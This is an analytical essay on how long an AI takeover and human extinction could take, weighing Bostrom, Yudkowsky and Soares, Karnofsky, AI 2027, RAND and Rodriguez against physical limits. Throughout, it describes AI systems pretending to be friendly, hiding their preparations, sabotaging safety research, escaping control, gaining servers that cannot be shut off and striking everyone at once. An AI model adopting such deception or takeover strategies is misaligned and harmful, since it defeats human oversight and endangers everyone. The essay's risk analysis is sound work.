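Waste heat limits industry on Earth whatever the machines' design, but people would reach their limit first, because many machines could keep working at average temperatures that would kill nearly all crops and animals. If industry doubled every year, its heat output would pass the level for 6 °C of warming after nine years, and could still grow more than tenfold before it matched the heat Earth gets from the Sun. Industry could then move into space, where it could spread out and radiate its heat without an atmosphere in the way. Greenblatt's largest category of deaths, those from industrial expansion, includes boiling the oceans. A fully automated economy would produce enough heat to do that between 13 and 14 years after it began doubling every year.

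## Could people die faster than the biosphere could be consumed?

Freitas's heat limit applies to turning all living matter into machines, but killing every person would take far less energy. McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, made this objection within weeks of Finney's. He pointed out that the machines would need to digest only what they used to move and copy themselves. If they turned a tenth of the living matter around them into new machines and merely disabled the rest, destruction could spread about ten times as fast as Freitas calculated. His 20 months would become two, and the shortest recalculated time, four weeks at an average temperature of 27 °C, would become about three days.

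McCluskey doubted that this was the fastest strategy. He thought the limit should depend on the least energy needed to disable living things. He didn't calculate it, but a generous estimate for people is easy to make. Eight billion people weigh about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, less than 0.01% of Freitas's figure for all life. If killing them released as much heat as converting their entire weight at 100 megajoules per kilogram, the total would be 4 × 10¹⁹ joules. Machines limited to the heat output that warms the Earth by 4 °C in Freitas's model could release that much in a little over an hour. If they released it all at once, it would warm the atmosphere by less than a hundredth of a degree.

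So the planet's ability to shed heat sets no useful minimum on how long the lethal phase would last. That limit still matters if people die as a by-product of something else, such as industry that overheats the Earth. If machines destroyed crops and wild plants but left people alone, most deaths would come from hunger, which takes weeks or months, and much longer for anyone with a large stock of food.

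### A long preparation and a short strike

Reaching people all over the planet takes time, but in Bostrom's takeover scenario the AI does this slow work before it acts openly. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading-group notes on that chapter of his book, divides the scenario into four stages. First, researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly good at improving itself. The AI then takes over its own improvement and becomes superintelligent. Next, it prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping human control if it needs to. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset so that they can't oppose it. Bostrom imagines this last stage could begin everywhere at one pre-arranged moment. In Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario, the AI also prepares first, and then everyone dies at once.

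An AI that set out to kill everyone would have a reason to strike everywhere at once. If people in one country began dying, people elsewhere could hide, cut off the power to data centres or fight back. A strike spread over a month would give most of its victims weeks to do so.

The strike could last a day whether the preparation took a month or thirty years. Writers who agree that the end would be sudden disagree about how long the AI would prepare in secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, expects a superintelligence to give no cause for alarm until it is confident that a first strike would succeed. But in *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, MIRI also expects any period in which the AI still needs people to be brief. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy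 thinks a machine that doesn't age could spend decades gaining trust and resources, until people depended on it for energy, finance and even major decisions and could no longer put up much resistance.

Both accounts assume that the AI can keep a secret. In Yampolskiy's version, it has to hide only its intentions. People want its services, so it can build up its influence openly. An AI that builds weapons also has to hide physical things, and the purchases, deliveries and electricity use that go with them.

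The longer the AI waits, the harder it is to stay hidden. If the chance of discovery is 1% a month, the AI has an 89% chance of staying hidden for a year but only a 30% chance of staying hidden for ten. At 5% a month, the chances are 54% for one year and 0.2% for ten. During that time, the developer might also replace the AI with a newer model that has different aims, or a rival AI might expose it. A plan that takes decades therefore needs either almost perfect concealment or a world in which people can't do without the AI even after they discover its aims.

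Secrecy is also harder if many AI systems have to cooperate. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagines hundreds of millions of AIs, each about as capable as a person, turning against humanity. He compares them to a population before a revolution, in which most behave well while they wait for an opportunity, and the occasional incident doesn't persuade people to stop using AI. He expects some warning signs but doubts that people could act on them in time, because revolutions can go from quiet to open fighting very quickly. However, he simply assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with one another, to ask what would happen next. If even a few of them reported the plan, people could shut down the sites that hold most of the servers. The AIs would therefore first need some computers that people couldn't switch off.

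AI systems in 2026 could not carry out such a plan. The International AI Safety Report for that year found them unable to cause a loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have already acted maliciously on their own, so people have had some warning.

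Early detection might not save people. McCluskey objected to Freitas's emphasis on it, pointing out that AIDS, wildfires and military invasions have all done enormous damage after people knew about them.

### The shortest lethal phase that physics allows

Suppose an AI in one place decides to strike. The time until a particular person dies is at least

*t* = *s*/*c* + *x*/*v* + *h*

Here *s* is the distance the command travels and *c* is the speed of light. The lethal process then covers the distance *x* from its nearest starting point to the person at speed *v*. The last term, *h*, is the time the body takes to die, which ranges from almost nothing in an explosion to days or weeks in many illnesses.

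The speed of light delays the command by at most 67 milliseconds on its way to the far side of the Earth. This delay matters only if the AI decides at the last moment. If it sets the time in advance, machines with accurate clocks can all start together without exchanging any signal.

The second term is usually much larger, and it depends on how far the process has to travel. Sound takes about 16 hours to get halfway round the Earth but only three seconds to cover a kilometre. Something moving at the speed of sound would reach everyone about 20,000 times sooner if it started within a kilometre of each person than if it started in one place. But an AI would have to use part of the build-up phase to put it that close to everyone.

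The extreme case is false-vacuum decay, which would spread from a single point at almost the speed of light. In physics, a vacuum is space in its lowest available energy state, but physicists don't know whether ours is the lowest possible. Measurements of two particles, the Higgs boson and the top quark, suggest that our vacuum may be only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow halfway down a hill. If a small region dropped into a lower state, it could form a bubble that kept growing and, in the worst case, destroyed all ordinary matter in its path.

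*The Signals of Doomsday I* (2025) explains that people would have practically no warning because the edge of the bubble would expand at nearly the speed of light, so any signal it gave off would arrive at almost the same time as the edge. A bubble that started on the Earth's surface would cross the planet in about 43 milliseconds, which is too short for anyone to notice.

Nobody knows a way to cause vacuum decay. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) asked 20 experts to estimate the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably make our vacuum decay, assuming it is metastable. Eleven answered zero. Some argued that the energy required is too high or that quantum theory rules it out. Another argument was that the early universe was extremely hot and dense, so if anything could trigger the decay, it would have happened then.

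That last argument is weaker than it seems. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023) finds that heat would also have strengthened the barrier that holds the vacuum in place, so decay would have been extremely slow at any temperature. It also concludes that cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly strike the Earth and other bodies, could not have triggered decay, because that would take many particles colliding at once at enormous energies, which has never happened. The universe's survival is therefore only limited evidence about what a deliberate attempt could do. The paper also considers hypothetical colliders of the distant future, far beyond anything people can build. Vacuum decay shows how short a lethal phase might be if the laws of nature allow it, but gives no reason to expect one that short.

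### Why the last people take the longest

Killing everyone can take much longer than killing most people. Suppose that half of the people still alive died each day. After a week, just over 99% of humanity would be dead, but about 62 million people would remain. The last person would die after about 33 days, because it takes 33 halvings to get from eight billion to one. The final 1% of deaths would therefore take almost four fifths of the time.

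Real survivors would probably last longer than this, because those who lived through the first week would tend to be the hardest to reach. Some would be on remote islands, at Antarctic stations or in submarines. Roughly ten people are usually in orbit, with months of supplies. Anyone in a sealed shelter stocked for two years could add two years to the lethal phase, unless something broke in. *Extinction of the human species* argues more generally that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe has to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

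In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, Luisa Rodriguez considers whether people would die out within about a generation of a catastrophe.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, with buildings and climate intact | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
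| 90%, with severe damage and a colder climate | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99%, with severe damage and a colder climate | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% to 99.9999% | 80,000 to 8,000 | Becomes more likely than not somewhere in this range |

Rodriguez expects leftover supplies to help a great deal. In the mildest case, after an initial struggle over food and other goods, what remained could keep a smaller population alive for one to ten years. During this "grace period" people could learn to farm, hunt and fish. She estimates that one to two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and thinks more than 50 million people would have the skills and resources to manage without modern infrastructure. But she also describes fit, well-supplied explorers who died in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers didn't know how to find food there.

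Her other main argument is that survivors would be scattered, so one drought or epidemic would be unlikely to kill them all. If there are *n* groups and each has the same chance *q* of dying out, independently of the others, the chance that all of them die out is

*P* = *qⁿ*

If eight million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of failure, the chance of extinction would be only about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same chance of failure for each, the chance of extinction would be 45%, but Rodriguez considers a 99% chance of failure implausible for groups that large.

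A population of 100 to 1,000 might have enough genetic diversity to recover. The turning point in the table is much higher because small groups could fail to grow food, suffer a natural disaster or never find one another. Rodriguez worries that they might also avoid one another for fear of infection. The range of 8,000 to 80,000 is a considered guess. She calls the work a first step, and spent only five to ten hours on one of its central questions, whether people could survive the first years without modern food, water and power.

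The assumption that groups survive or die independently is also the one most likely to fail if an AI caused the catastrophe. Unlike a drought, an AI that still worked after civilisation collapsed could search for survivors everywhere, so the fates of distant groups would be linked. Extinction would then be more likely than Rodriguez estimates, and its timing would depend on how long the search took.

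Without such a search, extinction could take most of a century, even if the catastrophe doomed humanity in a single day. The survivors might be too few for the population to recover but still live out their natural lives. A child among them could live another 80 years, and the lethal phase, as defined here, would last until that person died.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined these obstacles in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether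 it would try. They did not count catastrophes that left survivors able to rebuild.

They looked at nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate heating of the planet. Nuclear war would cause initial damage fastest, but they found no plausible way for it to kill everyone, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. People are too numerous and too widely spread, and the nuclear winter would probably be milder than the winter after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

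The RAND team could not rule out extinction by pandemic. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species, which is more optimistic than Rodriguez's estimate. The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, so an AI would have to take further action against them after the pandemic. Deliberate heating was the clearest threat, since it could in principle leave nowhere on Earth habitable. But it would require a huge industrial effort that stayed hidden for a long time, and the planet would then need time to warm. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team found it unclear how much AI would contribute.

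These findings are evidence against any of the three routes killing everyone within hours. The quickest would leave survivors, and the other two would need either a long follow-up or a long wait. However, the team noted that an attacker might combine several methods. It also warned that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could come well after the attack.

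RAND also concluded that none of these scenarios could cause extinction by accident. An AI would have to intend to kill everyone, control the necessary physical systems, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep working without human maintainers for long enough to finish the task. If it attacked before it could do that, it might fail while some people were still alive.

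The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objected in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, that RAND gave no reason why a superintelligence would restrict itself to three dangers people already know about. That is a fair criticism of treating the study as proof that extinction must be slow, because the study covers only three methods. But the reply doesn't describe a faster method, as one of its readers complained.

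Its stronger objection is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. By its figures, the Netherlands had nine million inhabitants and surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000. An AI might likewise gain control after relatively few deaths. If its control was secure, the AI would no longer have to surprise anyone or reach every isolated village on the same day. It could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan", and humanity might survive for centuries after losing any chance of preventing it.

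## How long do published takeover scenarios take, and how well do their timings hold up?

An AI in secure control would have no reason to hurry, and in AI 2027, the most detailed takeover scenario so far, it waits more than two years. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. In one of its two endings, the company keeps racing against a Chinese rival, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and people survive.

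Three other well-known accounts are less precise about timing. Yudkowsky and Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a story about an AI named Sable. Karnofsky's essay on his blog, Cold Takes, describes human-level AIs overpowering people by outnumbering them. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 essay, *What Failure Looks Like*, describes people gradually losing control of a world that AI systems run.

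| Scenario | Capability phase | Build-up phase | Lethal phase | Why the build-up takes longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | 9 months, from March to December 2027 | About 2½ years, to mid-2030 | Hours for most people, no time given for the rest | The AI wants to be certain of winning and of surviving without people |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Starts with a 16-hour run, ends late in the story | No overall duration | Starts before the AI is superintelligent | The AI still needs people and can't yet improve itself safely |
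| Cold Takes | None needed beyond human level | No duration | Not described | The AIs need money, allies and computers that people can't switch off |
| Christiano | Gradual, no dates | Gradual, no dates | Possibly a sudden collapse | People hand over work bit by bit because AI is useful |

Yudkowsky once suggested that an AI might develop nanotechnology in a week, but in a story he co-wrote, an AI called Sable spends a long time relying on people. Sable becomes dangerous during a single run on 200,000 chips, but it doesn't know how to build a smarter successor that would share its aims. It escapes, earns money and recruits helpers. An engineered disease then kills many people, and the survivors hand more and more of the economy to AI. Sable becomes superintelligent only after these deaths, and the last people die as its industry overheats the planet.

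Karnofsky supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the computers used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. The number is this high because he assumes that training takes so much computation. By the same calculation, the computers used for a run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, could run only about 32,000 copies for a year. But companies own far more computing power than one training run uses, and a million H100 chips could run ten million such AIs at once. Karnofsky doesn't estimate how long the AIs would need to use their numbers to establish a secure base. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so his scenario may have no lethal phase.

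Christiano describes two ways AI could go wrong. AI systems may get better at pursuing whatever people can measure, such as profits or reported crime, while people lose the ability to get what they actually care about. Some systems may also seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while that helps them gain it. People would come to depend on so many of these systems that they couldn't recover if the systems all failed together, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster. He gives no dates, but in a separate essay on takeoff speeds he expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The final collapse could be quick, but people would have been losing control for years before it, with no clear moment when they lost it.

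### Checking the dates

Only AI 2027 is specific enough to test. Its AI can do the job of the best human coder in March 2027 and of the best AI researcher in August, and by December it far exceeds people at every cognitive task. In September, 300,000 copies of the AI work at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to the labour of 15 million researchers, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about fiftyfold because scarce chips keep them waiting for experiments.

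The authors' forecasts have moved in both directions since then. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts was 2028 at publication and later slipped to about 2030. In early 2026 he moved his median date for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. If the whole scenario ran at 75% of its original pace, the killing would move from mid-2030 to early 2032. But the comparison covers only the early part of the scenario, before AI takes over research, so it doesn't test the timing of the robot build-up or the attack.

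The same update gives very fast takeoffs a lower probability than the group's earlier model did. The earlier model let software improvements take effect without counting the time needed to train a new AI that used them, a delay Ord calls the generation time. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have missed similar delays, so one of them now assumes a 25% chance that something will make the step from automated coding to expert-level AI take at least six months.

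Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave a median estimate of two years from automated coding to superintelligence, with roughly a one-in-five chance of more than ten, in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). The scenario takes nine months, which is faster than his median, though it starts counting from a slightly more advanced kind of coder.

The factory output assumed during the build-up looks even more optimistic. By the end of 2028, AI-run industrial zones in the scenario are producing a million robots a month. That is more than Denain and Rivière thought plausible for humanoids even two years later, although not all the scenario's robots are humanoid and a superintelligence manages the work. The superintelligence saves time by converting existing factories, as governments did in the Second World War.

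A slower build-up would postpone the deaths, but it might not save anyone. Lifland places the point of no return in late 2027, more than two years before the attack. He told AXRP that once that point has passed, the AI loses little by waiting, since the main remaining dangers are freak events such as a solar flare or an asteroid. He added that the authors hadn't thought much about the exact timing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives 2030 as the earliest date for an attack because by then AI would have automated enough of the economy to survive without people.

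The late-2027 date depends on a judgement about politics. In the story, an open coup in December 2027 would be risky for the AI because people could probably still switch it off. They lose control because they find the AI too useful and likeable to switch off. If a few more things went wrong in public during a long build-up, people might change their minds while they could still act.

Lifland also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%. Moving people out of the way, perhaps to Antarctica, would slow the AI's expansion only a little.

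### Do the arguments assume the speed they set out to prove?

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that five of Bostrom's arguments for a takeoff in days or hours are circular, because they are plausible only if some crucial part of the process is already that fast.

| Bostrom's argument | How AI might leap ahead | The essay's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Two subsystems | One part improves rapidly but adds nothing until it passes a threshold | Why would that part improve so rapidly? |
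| Narrow human range | All human intelligence may fit into a tiny part of the full scale | A short distance doesn't determine how long the crossing takes |
| Unread content | A capable AI could quickly absorb everything people have written | The slow step is designing a better AI |
| Spare hardware | A promising AI could move to far more computers | Its developers would already be using all they could get |
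| One missing insight | A final breakthrough could carry AI from below human level to far above it | Intelligence is too complicated to depend on one idea |

Bostrom's two-subsystem argument explains why a takeoff might surprise people, but not why it would take only hours. Suppose an AI is as capable as the stronger of its two parts. The stronger part improves by 10% a year, while the other starts out a hundred times weaker but doubles in ability every month. Observers see slow progress for almost seven months, until the second part overtakes the first. After that, they see the AI's ability double every month, though the second part had been doubling at that rate all along. A takeoff in hours would require that part to double in minutes, which the argument gives no reason to expect.

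Calling some of the other arguments "circular" is too strong. One reader of the essay replied that a shorter distance should usually take less time to cross, so the narrow human range is at least weak evidence for speed. Developers may also have had some room to scale up quickly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions rumours of a "pretraining overhang", meaning gains that companies could still get from pretraining, which might have made progress faster than usual in 2026. But developers would still have to do the training, which takes far longer than a few hours.

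Another reader quoted Christiano's observation that worse versions nearly always come before an important technology. He considers nuclear weapons the best exception, where the jump happened because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. He adds that a neural network can go from useless to excellent within days of training, but that what matters for takeoff is how much better it is than the AI before it.

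A reader's comment under the essay also relies on the circular reasoning that the essay criticizes. The reader, arguing that an AI could overpower armies within days, assumed self-replicating machines that double every 100 seconds and could therefore build a vast arsenal in about two hours. Someone else pointed out that one of the metals required is so scarce in seawater that the machines would have to process a volume comparable to the Mediterranean. The two-hour figure came entirely from the assumed doubling time and ignored the supply of materials.

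### Many steps, many routes

A story with many steps can fail at any of them. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, sets out six conditions that would together be enough for a fast catastrophe, where "fast" means anything from minutes to a couple of weeks:

- A superintelligent AI exists.
- It already knows enough to carry out its plan, or still has to learn.
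- If it has to learn, it learns quickly.
- It quickly turns that knowledge into control over something dangerous.
- Its knowledge and control are enough to cause a catastrophe.
- It uses them quickly.

Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, thinks learning is the weakest part of any plan that needs a new physical technology, because the AI has to wait for real tests. He makes exceptions for plans that need only software, where tests take seconds, and for plans that use a dangerous system that already exists and needs only someone to authorise its use.

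He illustrates the cost of waiting with a simulated researcher. With probability *β* it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of all ideas are useful, the chance that its next test pays off is

*p* = *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*

When one idea in 100 is useful, an ordinary researcher with a *β* of 0.1 succeeds in about 11% of tests. A perfect researcher succeeds in every test and is therefore about nine times as fast. However rare useful ideas become, the perfect researcher is never more than ten times as fast as the ordinary one. In Luuk's simulations, making each test take 100 times as long raised even the perfect researcher's total time from about 9 units to 902.

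Luuk, too, assumes part of his sceptical conclusion. His model shows how much testing matters, but it can't show that tests must be slow, because he fixes the length of a test in advance. Intelligence affects only which idea the simulated researcher tries next. The researcher can't invent a quicker test, run several side by side or work out the answer from old data, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to save time. The tenfold ceiling also comes from giving the ordinary researcher a score of 0.1. With a score of 0.01, the ceiling would be a hundredfold.

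Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also mislead. If each of six conditions had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all six would hold 26% of the time. Yudkowsky calls a common misuse of this calculation the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people list many stages, give each a cautious-looking probability and get a tiny result. They forget that later stages may become much more likely if the early ones succeed, and they leave out other routes to the same end. Three independent routes with a 26% chance each would give a 60% chance that at least one works.

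But routes to a fast catastrophe are rarely independent. If physical tests are slow, every plan that requires a new physical technology is slow, so adding ten more such plans would barely raise the chance of a fast catastrophe.

Scenario writers also reply that a story is only an example. Lifland called the technical details of AI 2027 an "existence proof" of something its authors find plausible. They gave its specific guess about the AI's goals a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. Lifland told AXRP that a realistic story even needs some unlikely events. An extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month has an 84% chance of happening at least once in five years, but an author who always picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include it.

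This is a fair defence against critics who reject a whole scenario because they doubt one detail. But "existence proof" is too strong a term for a story. Nobody can check that an AI could persuade a government or build a million robots a month on schedule, the way they could check an example in a mathematical proof. Even a sound example would show only that a takeover could take about five years, not whether a quicker route exists or whether most routes take fifty.

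### "A smarter mind would find a way"

Some people answer every obstacle by saying that a superintelligence would get round it. They often compare this to playing chess against a far stronger opponent, where you can predict that you will lose even though you can't predict the moves. AI 2027 uses the same comparison to explain how uncertain its later chapters are. But it doesn't rely on the comparison alone, because a scenario that merely claimed intelligence would find a way to win would lose much of its value.

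The chess comparison supports predictions about who would win better than predictions about how soon. Thousands of games confirm that stronger players beat weaker ones. The rules are also fully known, so we can tell that no player can give checkmate before the second move, and that doing it that soon requires very bad play by the opponent. The laws of physics would similarly limit a superintelligence, but nobody knows everything those laws allow, so the shortest time it would need to win is much harder to work out.

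That makes the general claim nearly impossible to refute. If a critic shows that one plan fails, defenders of the claim can say that the AI would choose another. They may be right, since people have often wrongly declared things impossible. But because "it would find a way" fits every observation, it gives no more reason to expect a takeover in three days than in thirty years.

Because AI 2027 dates its forecasts, its authors have been able to find some of their mistakes. They expected China's government to merge its AI projects and make computing power a high priority by mid-2026, and they now think this probably hasn't happened. The part of the scenario after superintelligence hasn't been tested this way, and if events did begin to match it, there might be little time left to learn from them.

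### How often do people argue about physics?

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) tries to identify where opposing arguments about AI diverge. First released in December 2025, it covers almost 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with many well-known AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately broke each guest's reasoning about AI into a conclusion and its premises, and a third compared their versions and produced the final one. The models sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

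The podcast yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The models paired optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met, looked for the premises they disagreed on, and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if another were settled. About 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts, and 11% about values.

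Physical limits came up rarely in the optimists' reasoning on existential risk, which Koçak and colleagues grouped into 38 arguments that appear 101 times in all. Two speakers argued that computing infrastructure takes years to build and that physical constraints would stop an AI from spreading rapidly. One said that the Earth lacks the energy and materials for a runaway AI. The count rises from three to five if it includes one speaker who expected bottlenecks to prevent an intelligence explosion and another who thought AI would die out without human infrastructure. Five more speakers ranked other dangers above AI, and the summary of their argument includes physical constraints as one of several reasons. The most common argument about speed, which ten speakers made, was that nobody can see a credible path to superintelligence in the near future.

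The pessimists hardly discussed physics either. Their arguments about speed were mostly that technology or AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it. These counts measure how often podcast guests raised a point, and an argument only two people make may still be correct. The guests aren't a random sample of experts, and the interviewer's questions influence what they talk about.

The speed of AI progress still matters a great deal to the dispute. In the study's comparison of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, with Yampolskiy, one of their root disagreements was whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of their other disagreements followed from it. People who argue about AI risk often disagree about how much time there will be, but seldom about which physical processes would take up that time.

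### Thirty-five seconds and ninety days

In AI 2027, people have about three months to act after monitoring reveals, in September 2027, that the AI is sabotaging safety research. In October, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the AI, and after December people probably have no chance of staying in control.

Companies can already switch an AI off in much less than the three months in this story. OpenAI's November 2026 report *Managing frontier AI risk* says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Three months is more than 200,000 times as long, so the speed of the switch would make no difference to this story. The delay comes from gathering convincing evidence and agreeing on a response.

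The 35 seconds a halt takes could matter more if AI thought much faster. The AI researchers in AI 2027, running at 50 times human speed, would experience it as about half an hour, and a mind running a million times faster than a person's would experience it as about 13 months. The order to halt can also stop only computers that the company controls. It would come too late to stop Sable once copies were running elsewhere, and Karnofsky's AIs would aim to have their own servers before anyone gave it. In Christiano's scenario, people may never see a reason to give the order.

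The proposal by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applies earlier. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also from November 2026, suggests a mandatory wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. This would set a legal minimum time between generations, even if the technology allowed faster progress. If a takeoff needed ten generations, the waits would add 20 to 30 months. In AI 2027, three waits, one between each milestone and the next, would extend the capability phase from 9 months to between 15 and 18.

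Luuk's simulations suggest that compulsory delays slow the most capable AI disproportionately, because it spends so little time on everything else. When he added approval steps to the software-only case, a superintelligent researcher's advantage over an ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

A company would find it hard to keep to the wait if its rivals didn't wait too. In AI 2027, the Chinese company is only two months behind OpenBrain in September 2027, so a 60-day wait by OpenBrain alone would use up its whole lead. By then OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so waiting 60 to 90 days would mean giving up what used to be nine to thirteen years of progress. The temptation to skip the wait would grow as AI became faster.

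Real pauses have been shorter. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic replied that its safeguards prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. OpenAI later stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access. A company can therefore stop for a week or two after seeing a problem, but nobody has yet tried stopping for three months with a competitor close behind.

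Even if everyone observed the wait, it would help only if people could use it to make the next model safe. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors tried to write a good ending in which a slowdown of two or three months was too short to solve that problem, but they couldn't find one that seemed realistic. In the good ending they published, those few months are enough. If the work took two years, a 90-day wait would be far too short.
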